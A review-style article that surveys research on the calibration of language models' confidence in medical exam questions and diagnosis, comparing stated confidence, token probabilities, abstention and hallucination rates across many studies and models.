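Medical examinations offer thousands of questions with agreed answers, which makes them the easiest place to compare a model's confidence with its correctness. Researchers record the model's answer and its confidence, then check the answer against the key. In models from 2023 and 2024, stated confidence predicted correctness poorly, and token probability predicted it much better. Newer models are more accurate and often better calibrated, but their results on examination questions have not reliably carried over to diagnosis.

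### Stated confidence in models from 2023 and 2024

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on licensing questions from five specialties. The 1,965 questions were 655 originals and two rephrasings of each, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Each model had to divide 100% confidence among the four options. On average, the models gave their answers 76.1% confidence when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong.

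Llama-3-70B had the largest gap in average confidence between correct and incorrect answers, at 5.9 points, although the paper's abstract gives GPT-4o's 5.4 points as the maximum. Neither gap is large enough to help a doctor much. GPT-4o's confidence scores had a standard deviation of about 15 points, so if they followed a bell curve, a 5.4-point gap would correspond to an AUROC of only about 0.60, where 0.50 is chance. Qwen2-7B, a small open model, was slightly more confident when it was wrong.

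Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology*, asked 48 models 300 questions from a self-assessment examination for gastroenterologists. They requested a single confidence score from 0 to 10. Both studies tested several of the same models, and most of these models' average confidence differed greatly between the studies.

| | Accuracy, Omar and colleagues | Confidence | Accuracy, Naderi and colleagues | Confidence |
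|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 69.7% | 74.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 71.7% | 68.5% | 70.4% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63.4% | 57.3% | 54.7% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.1% | 66.5% | 90.2% |

The first four models were underconfident in one study and overconfident in the other. One likely reason is how each study asked for confidence. A model that divides 100% among four options has to lower its confidence in one to raise it in another, while a model using a scale from 0 to 10 can easily answer 8 or 9 every time. The questions also differed, so this is not a controlled comparison. It still suggests that the finding "GPT-4o is overconfident" is incomplete without a description of how the researchers asked for its confidence.

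Confidence did a poor job of separating correct answers from incorrect ones with either request. GPT-4o's AUROC on the gastroenterology questions was 0.604, close to the rough estimate from the other study. The best of the 48 models, OpenAI's o1-mini, reached 0.626.

Of the 48 models, o1-preview had the lowest ECE, 0.100, and the highest accuracy, 81.6%. Its Brier score was 0.157. Replacing all its confidence scores with a fixed 81.6% would have given a better (lower) Brier score of 0.816 × 0.184, or 0.150. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would also have had better Brier scores if their confidence had been fixed at their own accuracy.

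Naderi and colleagues also compared confidence with difficulty, measured by the share of human candidates who answered each question correctly. For the three best-calibrated and three worst-calibrated models, accuracy fell as questions became harder, but confidence barely changed.

Parts of this design may have made the models look worse. Of the 300 questions, 138 came with images that the models did not receive, which could have lowered accuracy, though a model that could judge its own limits should also have lowered its confidence. The prompt told models to answer as an expert would, and the researchers suspect that this encouraged overconfidence. A length limit cut off some replies before the model gave a score, particularly in reasoning models. The study later appeared in a journal as *Across Generations, Sizes, and Types, Large Language Models Poorly Report Self-Confidence*, with the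 same main findings.

A statistically significant difference in confidence between right and wrong answers can still be useless for choosing which answers to check. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* (2025), GPT-4o gave a confidence of at least 8 to 165 of its 166 right answers and 67 of its 71 wrong ones. The difference was statistically significant, but accepting only those answers would have raised accuracy from 70.0% to just 71.1%.

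### Token probability compared with stated confidence

Bentegeac and colleagues recorded both measures for the same answers. In mid-2024 they gave nine models 2,522 questions in the style of the United States licensing examination. Token probability had the higher AUROC in all nine, including these five:

| | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
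| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1-70b | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The models' stated confidence scores were usually multiples of five and almost always above 80. A doctor cannot rank answers by confidence when nearly all have a score of 90 or 95. Token probabilities were also high, but they tended to spread across several options when the answer was wrong.

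For each model and measure, the researchers found the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. With GPT-4o's stated confidence, 26% of wrong answers were above the threshold, and accuracy above it was 95%. With token probability, the figures were 13% and 98%. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each threshold on the same questions they used to evaluate it.

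Token probability separated GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones well overall, but the best threshold was 100% after rounding. An answer with a token probability of 0.95 therefore fell below the threshold, in a group where only 66% of answers were right. A doctor who read 0.95 as a 95% chance of being right would have been misled.

GPT-4o's Brier score improved only from 0.10 with stated confidence to 0.09 with token probability, although its AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.87. GPT-4o was right 89% of the time, so stating 89% confidence on every question would also have scored about 0.10. Among the weaker models, Brier scores were as high as 0.42 for stated confidence (Phi-3-Mini) and 0.35 for token probability (Gemma 2-9b).

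The advantage of token probability also appeared on questions from India, France, Taiwan and mainland China, but its size varied. The AUROC for token probability fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8b on the mainland Chinese questions. Bentegeac and colleagues think these small models had probably seen too little Chinese text in training. A hospital would need to test token probability in the language its staff use.

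### Newer commercial models and differences between specialties

Boie and colleagues tested the accuracy and stated confidence of six commercial models, mostly from 2025, on 100 questions from each of 20 specialties. The questions came from MedMCQA, a large bank of undergraduate-level medical questions.

| | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
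| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, had the highest calibration error, and GPT-5 had about half as much. But the more accurate models were not always better calibrated. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration because it was overconfident. The two smaller GPT-5 models were also less well calibrated than the full-size one, which matters to a hospital considering a cheaper version.

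The average expected calibration error ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. The models were systematically overconfident in social and preventive medicine. Boie and colleagues suggest that answers in this field may be more ambiguous, but they did not control for question difficulty or style.

Some of the spread is probably due to chance. A perfectly calibrated model that stated 90% on each of 100 questions would still have an average ECE of about 0.024, because it would rarely get exactly 90 right. That is too small to explain 0.141, but large enough to make small differences between specialties unreliable.

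The study did not report AUROC, so it does not show whether a doctor could use the scores to find the errors.

### Whether an ECE of 0.10 means one confident error in ten

Boie and colleagues' inference that an ECE of 0.10 means at least one confident error in ten fails because underconfidence also raises ECE.

*Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) reports a counterexample. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna answered 97.7% of 172 English-language examination questions correctly and gave its answers an average probability of 91.4%. Its ECE was 0.062, all of it from underconfidence. All 127 answers with a probability of at least 0.90 were correct, whereas Boie and colleagues' reasoning would imply that about one answer in sixteen was confidently wrong.

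The inference is partly correct if the model is overconfident in every bin. ECE then equals mean confidence minus accuracy, so

$$\text{share wrong} = (1-\text{mean confidence}) + \mathrm{ECE} \;\geq\; \mathrm{ECE}$$

If an ECE of 0.10 comes entirely from overconfidence, at least one answer in ten is wrong, but the wrong answers need not be confident ones. A model that states 60% confidence on every answer and gets half of them right has an ECE of 0.10 and no errors at or above 90% confidence. Gemini 2.5, however, got 9.6% of answers wrong, and if its ECE came entirely from overconfidence, its average confidence was about 99.8%, so nearly all its errors would have been confident.

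### Four open models on the Spanish residency examination

Hospitals that cannot send patient data to an outside company may prefer an open model that runs on their own hardware. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues tested four such models from 2025 on 1,552 questions from eight years of Spain's residency examination, the MIR. The strongest, Gemma-3-27B, would have ranked about 1,628th in the 2023 examination, high enough to choose from 43 of 45 specialties.

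All four models were heavily overconfident. Their average token probabilities were between 0.91 and 0.99, but their accuracy was between 62% and 76%, and ECE ranged from 0.21 to 0.29. Most answers had a probability above 0.9. In nearly every bin below that level, fewer than half of the answers were right. The probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.80 for the three larger models and 0.76 for the smallest.

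MedGemma-27B had a lower ECE than Gemma-3-27B, but its confidence was no better at discriminating correct from incorrect answers. It was also less accurate, which lowered its score by about three net points per 100 questions under the examination's marking rule. On the newest examination, the two models were equally accurate and MedGemma's advantage in ECE was larger, but that comparison includes only 194 questions.

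The researchers also tested whether the models could raise their marks by leaving questions blank. Under the marking rule, a question is worth answering if the answer has more than a 25% chance of being right. The researchers estimated this chance from the model's accuracy at similar confidence levels on the other seven examinations. For every model on every examination, the best policy was to answer every question, because even the least confident answers were right more than a quarter of the time.

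| | Accuracy | Accuracy of the least confident tenth | Right answers with an unsound reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 75.8% | 38.7% | 13% |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.6% | 44.5% | 19% |
| MedGemma-27B | 73.5% | 36.8% | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.1% | 30.3% | 38% |

This result comes from the mild penalty for wrong answers and does not mean that the confidence scores were useless. Gemma's least confident answers earn about 18 net points per 100 questions under the MIR rule. If one wrong answer cancelled nine right ones, the same answers would lose about 513 points, and leaving them blank would be far better. Abstaining could therefore still help in a clinic.

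The last column of the table comes from a separate test of reasoning. The researchers asked each model to explain why it accepted or rejected each option, and a larger language model, Llama-3.3-70B, compared the explanations with published physician commentary. A right answer counted as unsound if the model had rejected at least one wrong option for a bad reason. In one case, MedGemma correctly attributed new finger clubbing in a former smoker to lung cancer, but it ruled out pulmonary fibrosis, a classic cause of clubbing, by saying that fibrosis does not usually cause it.

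Confidence was no lower for right answers with unsound reasons than for right answers with sound ones. A doctor or student who relies on the explanation therefore can't tell from the score that the reasoning is unsound. The exact percentages are uncertain because no physician checked the grading and Llama sometimes misread reasons that involved negatives. These misreadings would make the rates of unsound reasoning too high.

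Asking Gemma to explain each option also lowered its accuracy on the same 108 questions, from 77% when it gave only an option number to 62%. A calibration result for option numbers alone may therefore not apply to a product that explains its answers.

### What a decision model is

A decision model chooses among options the user supplies and returns a probability for each one, without writing text. Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, made this type of model popular, and more than 100 such models were on independent leaderboards within a month. The user sends a description of the case and a question with its allowed answers, such as a list of possible diagnoses. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) explains that Jev reads the whole input at once and returns all its outputs together. TypeSafe AI trains Jev to make its probabilities match how often its answers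 are right, while most language models learn to produce text that people prefer.

The format makes some hallucinations impossible. A decision model cannot invent a drug that is not on the list, but it can still choose the wrong drug with high confidence. It also gives no reasoning that a doctor could check. Its main practical advantages are speed and cost. In the rheumatology study, Jev took about a third of a second per English examination question and cost about two cents per 1,000 questions. GPT-6 Sol, a leading text-generating model from OpenAI, took two seconds per question and cost $1.52 per 1,000.

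### From examination questions to diagnosis

Madrid-García and colleagues gave the same models two kinds of task in October 2026. The first was 172 rheumatology questions from past MIR examinations, in Spanish and English. The second was 70 diagnostic vignettes, mostly published reports of rare diseases and conditions that resemble them, each with between 5 and 18 candidate diagnoses. The correct diagnosis was among the candidates in 52 of the vignettes.

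GPT-6 Sol wrote a probability for each option when prompted. The other models returned probabilities directly, including GPT-6 Luna, which the researchers used through OpenAI's service for decisions. In the tables, coverage is the share of answers with a probability of at least 0.90, and the last column gives the accuracy of those answers.

Examination questions, in English:

| | Accuracy | ECE | Coverage at 0.90 | Accuracy at 0.90 |
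|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.4% | 0.014 | 98.8% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.7% | 0.062 | 73.8% | 100% |
| Clef | 93.0% | 0.034 | 79.7% | 96.4% |
| Jev 1.13 | 91.9% | 0.010 | 76.7% | 98.5% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 86.0% | 0.073 | 80.2% | 95.7% |

The 52 vignettes with a correct option:

| | Accuracy | ECE | Coverage at 0.90 | Accuracy at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.9% | 0.074 | 44.2% | 100% |
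| GPT-6 Luna | 63.5% | 0.113 | 42.3% | 95.5% |
| Clef | 59.6% | 0.066 | 9.6% | 100% |
| Jev 1.13 | 50.0% | 0.174 | 25.0% | 84.6% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 40.4% | 0.331 | 28.8% | 73.3% |

A fifth decision model, Laya, performed close to random guessing on both tasks. It still gave 13 of its vignette answers a probability of at least 0.90, and 12 of those were wrong.

Jev's results give the clearest reason not to rely on examination scores. On the English examination questions, it was almost perfectly calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.916. On the vignettes, its average probability was 65.9% but its accuracy was only 50.0%, and its AUROC fell to 0.737. A hospital that had chosen the threshold on examination questions would have expected an error rate of 1.5% among answers at or above it, but the rate on the vignettes was 15.4% (two of 13).

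GPT-6 Luna was underconfident by about six percentage points on the examination questions but overconfident by about seven on the vignettes. Raising its probabilities to correct the underconfidence would have made the overconfidence worse.

A poorly calibrated model could still discriminate well between correct and incorrect answers. Microsoft-Decision-1 was far too confident on the vignettes, but its AUROC was 0.811, higher than Jev's. Recalibrating the model on similar cases could make its scores more useful, although it would still be the least accurate of the five models in the table. Clef had the lowest ECE on the vignettes, but only five of its answers reached the threshold, so a doctor would have had to review the other 47.

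A larger comparison also found that calibration changed with the task, but did not always worsen. In September 2026, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho tested Jev and GPT-6 Sol on the 1,373 examination questions in MetaMedQA and on 915 difficult diagnostic cases from the DiagnosisArena benchmark.

| | ECE | AUROC | Coverage at 0.90 | Accuracy at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, examination questions | 0.063 | 0.845 | 52.9% | 93.4% |
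| Jev, diagnostic cases | 0.105 | 0.645 | 17.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol, examination questions | 0.146 | 0.801 | 93.2% | 85.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol, diagnostic cases | 0.084 | 0.768 | 71.1% | 91.1% |

Jev again did much worse on diagnosis, but GPT-6 Sol was better calibrated on the diagnostic cases than on the examination questions. This is probably because MetaMedQA includes 277 questions whose correct answer is "None of the above" or "I don't know or cannot answer", and these account for about 178 of GPT-6 Sol's 237 errors. GPT-6 Sol had an ECE of 0.014 on the rheumatology examination, so a model that is well calibrated on one examination may not be on another.

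Comparing models at a single confidence threshold can also mislead. On the examination questions, Jev looks safer than GPT-6 Sol at 0.90 because its accepted answers were more accurate, but far fewer of its answers met the threshold. When the researchers raised GPT-6 Sol's threshold to keep only its most confident 52.8% of answers, 94.2% were correct, about the same as for Jev at similar coverage.

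The wording of the request also affects decision models. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of Jev on 8,742 items from 15 medical datasets. When Jev 1.13 chose among all the options at once, it gave 1,819 answers a probability of exactly 1, and 102 of them were wrong. The researchers then asked about each option separately ("Is appendicitis the correct diagnosis?") and rescaled the "yes" probabilities to sum to 1. At a threshold of 0.90, accuracy rose from about 80% to between 90% and 97%, depending on the version, while coverage fell from about 41% to between 19% and 25%.

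Jev's accuracy was also higher when the researchers kept the same number of answers from each method, so the improvement did not come only from accepting fewer answers. But the same change lowered the accuracy of another decision model, D3-27B, from 97.9% to 91.5% at 20% coverage.

The overall figures also hide differences between tasks. On the separate questions, 70% to 78% of Jev's answers at or above the threshold came from two of the 15 datasets, both easy for Jev. A hospital whose work resembled the other 13 datasets could not rely on the combined accuracy.

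A low ECE does not mean that a model is accurate, either. In *General Decision Models* (2026), the very small model kev-0.8b had an ECE of 0.030 on 200 Chinese medical examination questions, lower than Jev's 0.044, but it answered only 41.0% of them correctly, while Jev answered 86.5% correctly.

### When the correct diagnosis is not an option

In the other 18 rheumatology vignettes, none of the candidates was the correct diagnosis, so every answer was wrong. A decision model's probabilities must sum to one across the options it receives, so the least implausible option can get a high probability even when all of them are wrong.

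A confidence threshold of 0.90 would have sent most of the 18 cases to a doctor. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Jev and Microsoft-Decision-1 each gave only one of the 18 answers a probability of at least 0.90, and Clef gave none. But when few answers pass the threshold, even one such error can lower accuracy by several percentage points. Adding the 18 cases lowered Jev's accuracy among answers that passed from 84.6% to 78.6%, and GPT-6 Luna's from 95.5% to 91.3%.

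Adding "None of the above" to every list was not enough to make the models reliably identify cases where the correct diagnosis was missing. When the researchers reran the vignettes with this option, GPT-6 Luna chose it in 4 of those 18 cases and Microsoft-Decision-1 in 3. GPT-6 Sol, Jev and Clef never did. Laya chose it in 9, but also in 32 of the 52 cases where a listed diagnosis was correct.

### Fixed options, familiar questions and too few errors

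Diagnosis is much easier when a model can choose from four options, one of which is correct, but clinicians have no such list when they see a patient. On DiagnosisArena, OpenAI's earlier model o1 was right in 61.9% of cases when it chose from a list and in 31.1% when it had to name the diagnosis itself. Confidence measured on multiple-choice questions may therefore be far too high for open-ended diagnosis.

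Examination questions can also contain enough clues for a model to answer them without other evidence. On 171 MIR questions with images, Gemma-3-27B was right 67.8% of the time with the correct image, 69.6% with no image and 67.3% with an image from a different question. Its accuracy on these questions is therefore not evidence that it can read a scan.

Models may also have seen the questions and answers in training (contamination), which would raise both accuracy and confidence on the test but not in a clinic. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues checked for this with the examination held in January 2026, after all four of the models they tested had been released. The models scored 1.2 to 4.9 percentage points higher on it than on the older examinations, so memorised answers probably do not explain the results.

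That check does not cover the GPT-6 models. The newest questions in the rheumatology study date from January 2026, and GPT-6 Sol's training data runs to April 2026. Of the 70 vignettes, 60 are published case reports.

The best models now make too few errors on some examinations for researchers to test whether their confidence tracks correctness. GPT-6 Sol got only one of the 172 rheumatology questions wrong, so its AUROC would not be meaningful. Even that error is doubtful. The question, from 2011–2012, asked for the most effective way to prevent hip fractures, and the official answer was physical activity. GPT-6 Sol, Jev, GPT-6 Luna and Microsoft-Decision-1 all chose bisphosphonates, a class of drugs that strengthen bone. The researchers note that the official answer may no longer reflect current practice.

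The vignettes are hard enough to produce errors, but only 52 of them have a correct option. All 23 of GPT-6 Sol's answers at or above the threshold were right, but a sample that small is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%.

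## Tests with missing facts, false details, absent answers and difficult scans

An exam question normally includes a correct option and enough information to find it, but a patient's record may lack a result needed for the diagnosis, contain a mistake, or describe a disease that nobody has considered yet. Some researchers have therefore built tests in which the right response is to decline to answer, lower the stated confidence or question the premise. Most models answer anyway, and their confidence usually falls much less than their accuracy.

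### Questions with no correct option

*Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025) introduced MetaMedQA, a set of 1,373 multiple-choice questions. Metacognition is the ability to monitor one's own thinking, including noticing when one doesn't know something. The right choice is "None of the above" in 115 of the questions and "I don't know or cannot answer" in about 160 more.

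Suppose a question describes a typical case of appendicitis, but the options are gallstones, gastritis, a kidney stone and "None of the above". A student who recognises appendicitis will choose "None of the above". A model that picks the closest match among the named diseases may choose gallstones, although it would have chosen appendicitis if it had been listed.

Griot and colleagues tested twelve models and found serious weaknesses in all of them. The models often failed to recognise the limits of their knowledge, and they gave confident answers even when the correct option was absent.

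Newer models still have this problem. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho's figures for GPT-6 Sol, from September 2026, imply that it got about 64% of these special questions wrong, against 5% of the ordinary ones. About 180 of its 237 errors had a probability of at least 0.90. Even if all its errors on ordinary questions were among those 180, at least 120 of them were on the 277 special questions. Accepting every answer with a probability of at least 0.90 would therefore have meant accepting wrong answers to more than 40% of the questions where doubt was warranted.

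### When the evidence gets weaker

In August 2026, Nazzal varied the evidence instead of removing the answer, and reached a more favourable conclusion. The 45 invented vignettes describe older people whose memory or thinking has declined, and the model has to choose between Alzheimer-type disease and depression. The evidence has five levels, from strongly favouring one diagnosis to strongly favouring the other. At each level, some vignettes are clear, some include conflicting signs, and some leave out useful information, such as a relative's account or a cognitive test.

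Nazzal presented every vignette in three prompt formats, for a total of 135 trials. The main model was gpt-4.1-nano, a small model. The table gives its average stated confidence in each condition, with its accuracy in brackets. The evenly balanced cases have no right answer.

| Evidence | Clear | Conflicting | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for Alzheimer-type | 85% (100%) | 81% (100%) | 78% (100%) |
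| Moderate for Alzheimer-type | 85% (100%) | 73% (44%) | 69% (78%) |
| Evenly balanced | 70% | 71% | 64% |
| Moderate for depression | 81% (100%) | 76% (100%) | 71% (100%) |
| Strong for depression | 85% (100%) | 83% (100%) | 75% (100%) |

Confidence followed the evidence to some extent. It was highest in clear, strong cases and lowest when the evidence was balanced and incomplete. After allowing for the strength of the evidence, missing information lowered confidence by about five points, but conflicting information had almost no effect. This is worrying because a doctor would usually want a warning when findings conflict.

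All seven errors were in moderate Alzheimer-type cases. Five were in cases with conflicting signs, where the model tended to choose depression. Its confidence in those five wrong answers averaged 70%, almost the same as the 71% it gave to moderate depression cases with missing information, all of which it got right. A doctor could not have used the model's confidence to tell these wrong answers from the right ones.

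The overall AUROC of 0.876 is imprecise because it depends on only those seven errors. The failure zone consists of nine trials from only three vignettes. If the true accuracy there were 73%, matching the confidence, nine independent trials would produce four or fewer right answers about 7% of the time. Nazzal describes the study as a pilot, and confirming the weakness would require more vignettes of this kind.

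The test also covered four other OpenAI models. GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.919 and gpt-5-nano had 0.644. The gpt-4.1-mini model was more accurate than gpt-4.1-nano but had a lower AUROC (0.786). GPT-5.5 made no errors, so its AUROC was undefined. Its average confidence was 78.6%, far too low for a model that was always right, although its confidence varied with the evidence.

Script concordance tests assess how doctors handle new evidence. The candidate reads a case, forms a hypothesis about the diagnosis or treatment, and then receives more information. AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* reports a study in which language models often did worse than senior residents on these tests because of overconfidence. This fits Nazzal's finding that conflicting signs had little effect on confidence.

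### Two meanings of metacognition

Griot and colleagues concluded that models lack essential metacognition, while Nazzal found that a small model had some. Both findings can be right because the studies measured different abilities. MetaMedQA, the test Griot and colleagues used, measures whether a model rejects the listed answers or indicates that it cannot answer. Nazzal tested whether the small model's confidence was higher when the evidence was stronger and the answer was right.

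A model can give lower confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones without being able to recognize when no listed disease is correct. A model that always picked a named disease, giving 95% probability to right answers and 55% to wrong ones, would have a perfect AUROC but fail every MetaMedQA question whose right answer is "None of the above". GPT-6 Sol came close to this on the rheumatology vignettes without a correct option, where it never chose "None of the above" but rarely gave its answers a high probability.

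*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) argues, from a reanalysis of MetaMedQA with gpt-4.1-nano and GPT-5.5, that discrimination, recognition of a missing answer, recognition of an unanswerable question and abstention are separate abilities. A system that sends low-confidence cases to a doctor needs good discrimination but can work without the model saying "I don't know", whereas a patient who reads only the answer needs the model to say it.

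### Removing the correct option from 500 questions

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, measured abstention and confidence together. They took 500 questions from MedMCQA, the question bank that Boie and colleagues also used, and tested five models from 2024 and 2025. Their main safety measure is the unsafe confident error rate, the share of all questions on which the model is wrong and states a confidence at or above a threshold $\tau$:

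$$\mathrm{UCER}_\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_i \neq y_i \ \text{and}\ c_i \geq \tau\right]$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's answer, $y_i$ is the correct answer and $c_i$ is the stated confidence. The researchers set the threshold at 0.8. Because the denominator counts all questions, a model can get a low rate either by making few errors or by rarely being confident.

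In the first experiment, the questions stayed the same but the prompt warned that some information might be missing. The strongest warning told the model to answer cautiously if it was uncertain. Average confidence fell only slightly, from 90.9% to 89.5% for GPT-4o and from 80.9% to 79.8% for GPT-5. Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude that such warnings do not meaningfully help. But confident errors fell from 24.8% of questions to 16.2% for GPT-4o-mini and from 18.0% to 13.0% for GPT-4o, so a small drop in confidence can still bring a fair number of errors below a threshold.

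It is also unclear whether confidence should have fallen much. The warning was misleading because the questions were as complete as before, so ignoring it was arguably sensible.

The second experiment is harder to dismiss. The researchers replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The table compares the original questions, asked without warnings, with the altered ones.

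| | Abstained, altered questions | Average confidence, original | Average confidence, altered | Confident errors, original | Confident errors, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 90.9% | 86.3% | 18.0% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 90.1% | 87.1% | 24.8% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 80.9% | 69.1% | 3.4% | 18.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 98.7% | 99.8% | 49.8% | 76.0% |

The fifth model, LLaMA-3-8B, abstained on 15.6% of the altered questions. Its rate of confident errors was roughly 80%, though the paper's figures for its errors are slightly inconsistent.

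GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o on abstention, abstaining only half as often, but about 23% of its wrong answers were confident, compared with about 69% of GPT-4o's. A hospital that reviewed every answer with a confidence below 0.8 would have been much safer with GPT-5. It would probably also have had to review many correct answers, because GPT-5's average confidence on the original questions was barely above 0.8.

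Token probability was lower than stated confidence in the two small open models. Mistral-7B's stated confidence averaged 99.8%, but its token probability averaged 0.66. For LLaMA-3-8B, the figures were 97% and 0.28, the latter close to the 0.25 that an even spread over four options would give. The paper does not give token probabilities for the original questions, so readers cannot tell whether deleting the correct option lowered them.

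The wording of the new option, "Insufficient information", probably made the models look worse. If a question asks which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy and the researchers delete vitamin C from the options, the question still contains all the information needed. The natural reply is "None of the above", and "Insufficient information" is not really true. Despite the paper's title, the experiment removes answers and leaves the clinical information intact. Nazzal's vignettes more closely resemble the case of a patient whose test results have not arrived.

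### Declining too often

A model that abstained on every question would have scored 100% in that second experiment, because none of its questions had a right answer. A fair test has to include both answerable and unanswerable questions. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) uses 154 questions that cannot be answered from the accompanying report and 460 that can. The false-answer rate is the share of unanswerable questions that a model answers, and the over-abstention rate is the share of answerable questions that it declines. A model that always abstains has a false-answer rate of zero and an over-abstention rate of 100%.

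Separating the two also makes prompt changes easier to evaluate. The same study includes up to three worked examples in the prompt, the last of them an unanswerable question, and distinguishes changes in whether the model answers from changes in the answer it extracts. A hospital that tells a model to be careful could lower the false-answer rate without noticing that the model now declines questions the report does answer.

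### One invented detail in a case

Questions can also contain false details. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) gave six models 300 vignettes written by physicians, each with one invented detail. These details included a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign" (HealthDay, *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*). The researchers counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the detail as if it were real.

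Omar, Sorin and colleagues found hallucination rates of 50% to 82% across models and prompts. A one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best of the six models, the rate fell from 53% to 23%. The effect was much larger than that of the warnings in Tahermazandarani and colleagues' experiment. One possible reason is that the warning was true in this study, so a model that followed it had a false detail to find.

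Changing the temperature made no significant difference. This is not surprising, because a note that mentions a blood test is most likely to continue with text that treats the test as real.

The study did not rely on confidence scores, so it cannot show whether the false explanations would have come with low ones. Their wording gave little warning. Senior researcher Eyal Klang said in a news release quoted by HealthDay that one made-up term could trigger a "detailed, decisive response". The six models are now old, but newer models are not necessarily safer. According to the software company Respan, a 2026 follow-up in *npj Digital Medicine* found a rate of 65% for GPT-5 with the default prompt, compared with 53% for GPT-4o.

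*Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) reports an audit of orthodontic advice in which 45 of the 100 items name something that doesn't exist. Any substantive explanation of an invented term must be unsupported, so reviewers can mark it easily, without debating the medical literature. Allaf and Ozcan also graded the errors by severity, because a dentist who acts on a fabricated treatment protocol may harm someone, while a fabricated citation mostly wastes time.

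Real notes seldom contain invented blood tests, but they do contain misspelt drug names, old diagnoses copied forward, and results that belong to another patient. An invented name is in one way easier to catch, because no textbook mentions it, whereas nothing in a note shows that an ordinary potassium result came from the wrong patient. The rates from this experiment are therefore a poor guide to how often errors in real notes mislead a model. Because every vignette contained a false detail, the experiment also could not test whether the caution also made models doubt real but rare tests.

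### Scoring doubt on difficult scans

Radiologists often have to decide whether an image supports a diagnosis at all. The first version of *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, a test from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, measured only accuracy on 50 difficult cases (Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza, 2025). Radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, Datta and colleagues reported that Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through its programming interface.

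The second version, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases and also scores confidence. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the model rates its confidence in each answer from 0 to 4 or says "I don't know". A high-confidence answer earns full points if it is right and loses the same number if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum is 2,000 points, or 10 per case if all cases count equally.

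Here is how three imaginary readers would score on ten scans, assuming for illustration that medium confidence is worth 5 points.

| | Answers | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 6 right and 4 wrong, all with high confidence | 60% | 60 − 40 = 20 |
| Reader B | 5 right and 1 wrong with high confidence, 4 "I don't know" | 50% | 50 − 10 = 40 |
| Reader C | 6 right with high confidence, 4 wrong with medium confidence | 60% | 60 − 20 = 40 |

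Reader B has the lowest accuracy but twice Reader A's score, because it declined most of the cases it would have got wrong. Reader C answered every case and matched Reader B's score by being less confident when it was wrong.

The rule has a weakness if gains and losses match at every level of confidence. An answer with a probability $p$ of being right and a stake of $w$ points then has an expected score of

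$$wp - w(1-p) = w(2p-1)$$

Whenever $p$ is above 0.5, a larger stake gives a higher expected score. The best strategy is therefore to claim the highest confidence in any answer that is more likely right than wrong, and to decline the rest. A model that did this would give a 55% guess and a near-certain diagnosis the same rating, which would not help a doctor decide which findings to check. The score rewards sensible abstention more than fine calibration.

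A panel of radiologists scored 988.7 points, and the best of 16 models scored 758. The Decoder names a different leader on each of three measures:

| Measure | Leading model |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Google's Gemini 3 Pro |
| Confidence-weighted score | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 |
| Handover of uncertain cases to a specialist | Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 |

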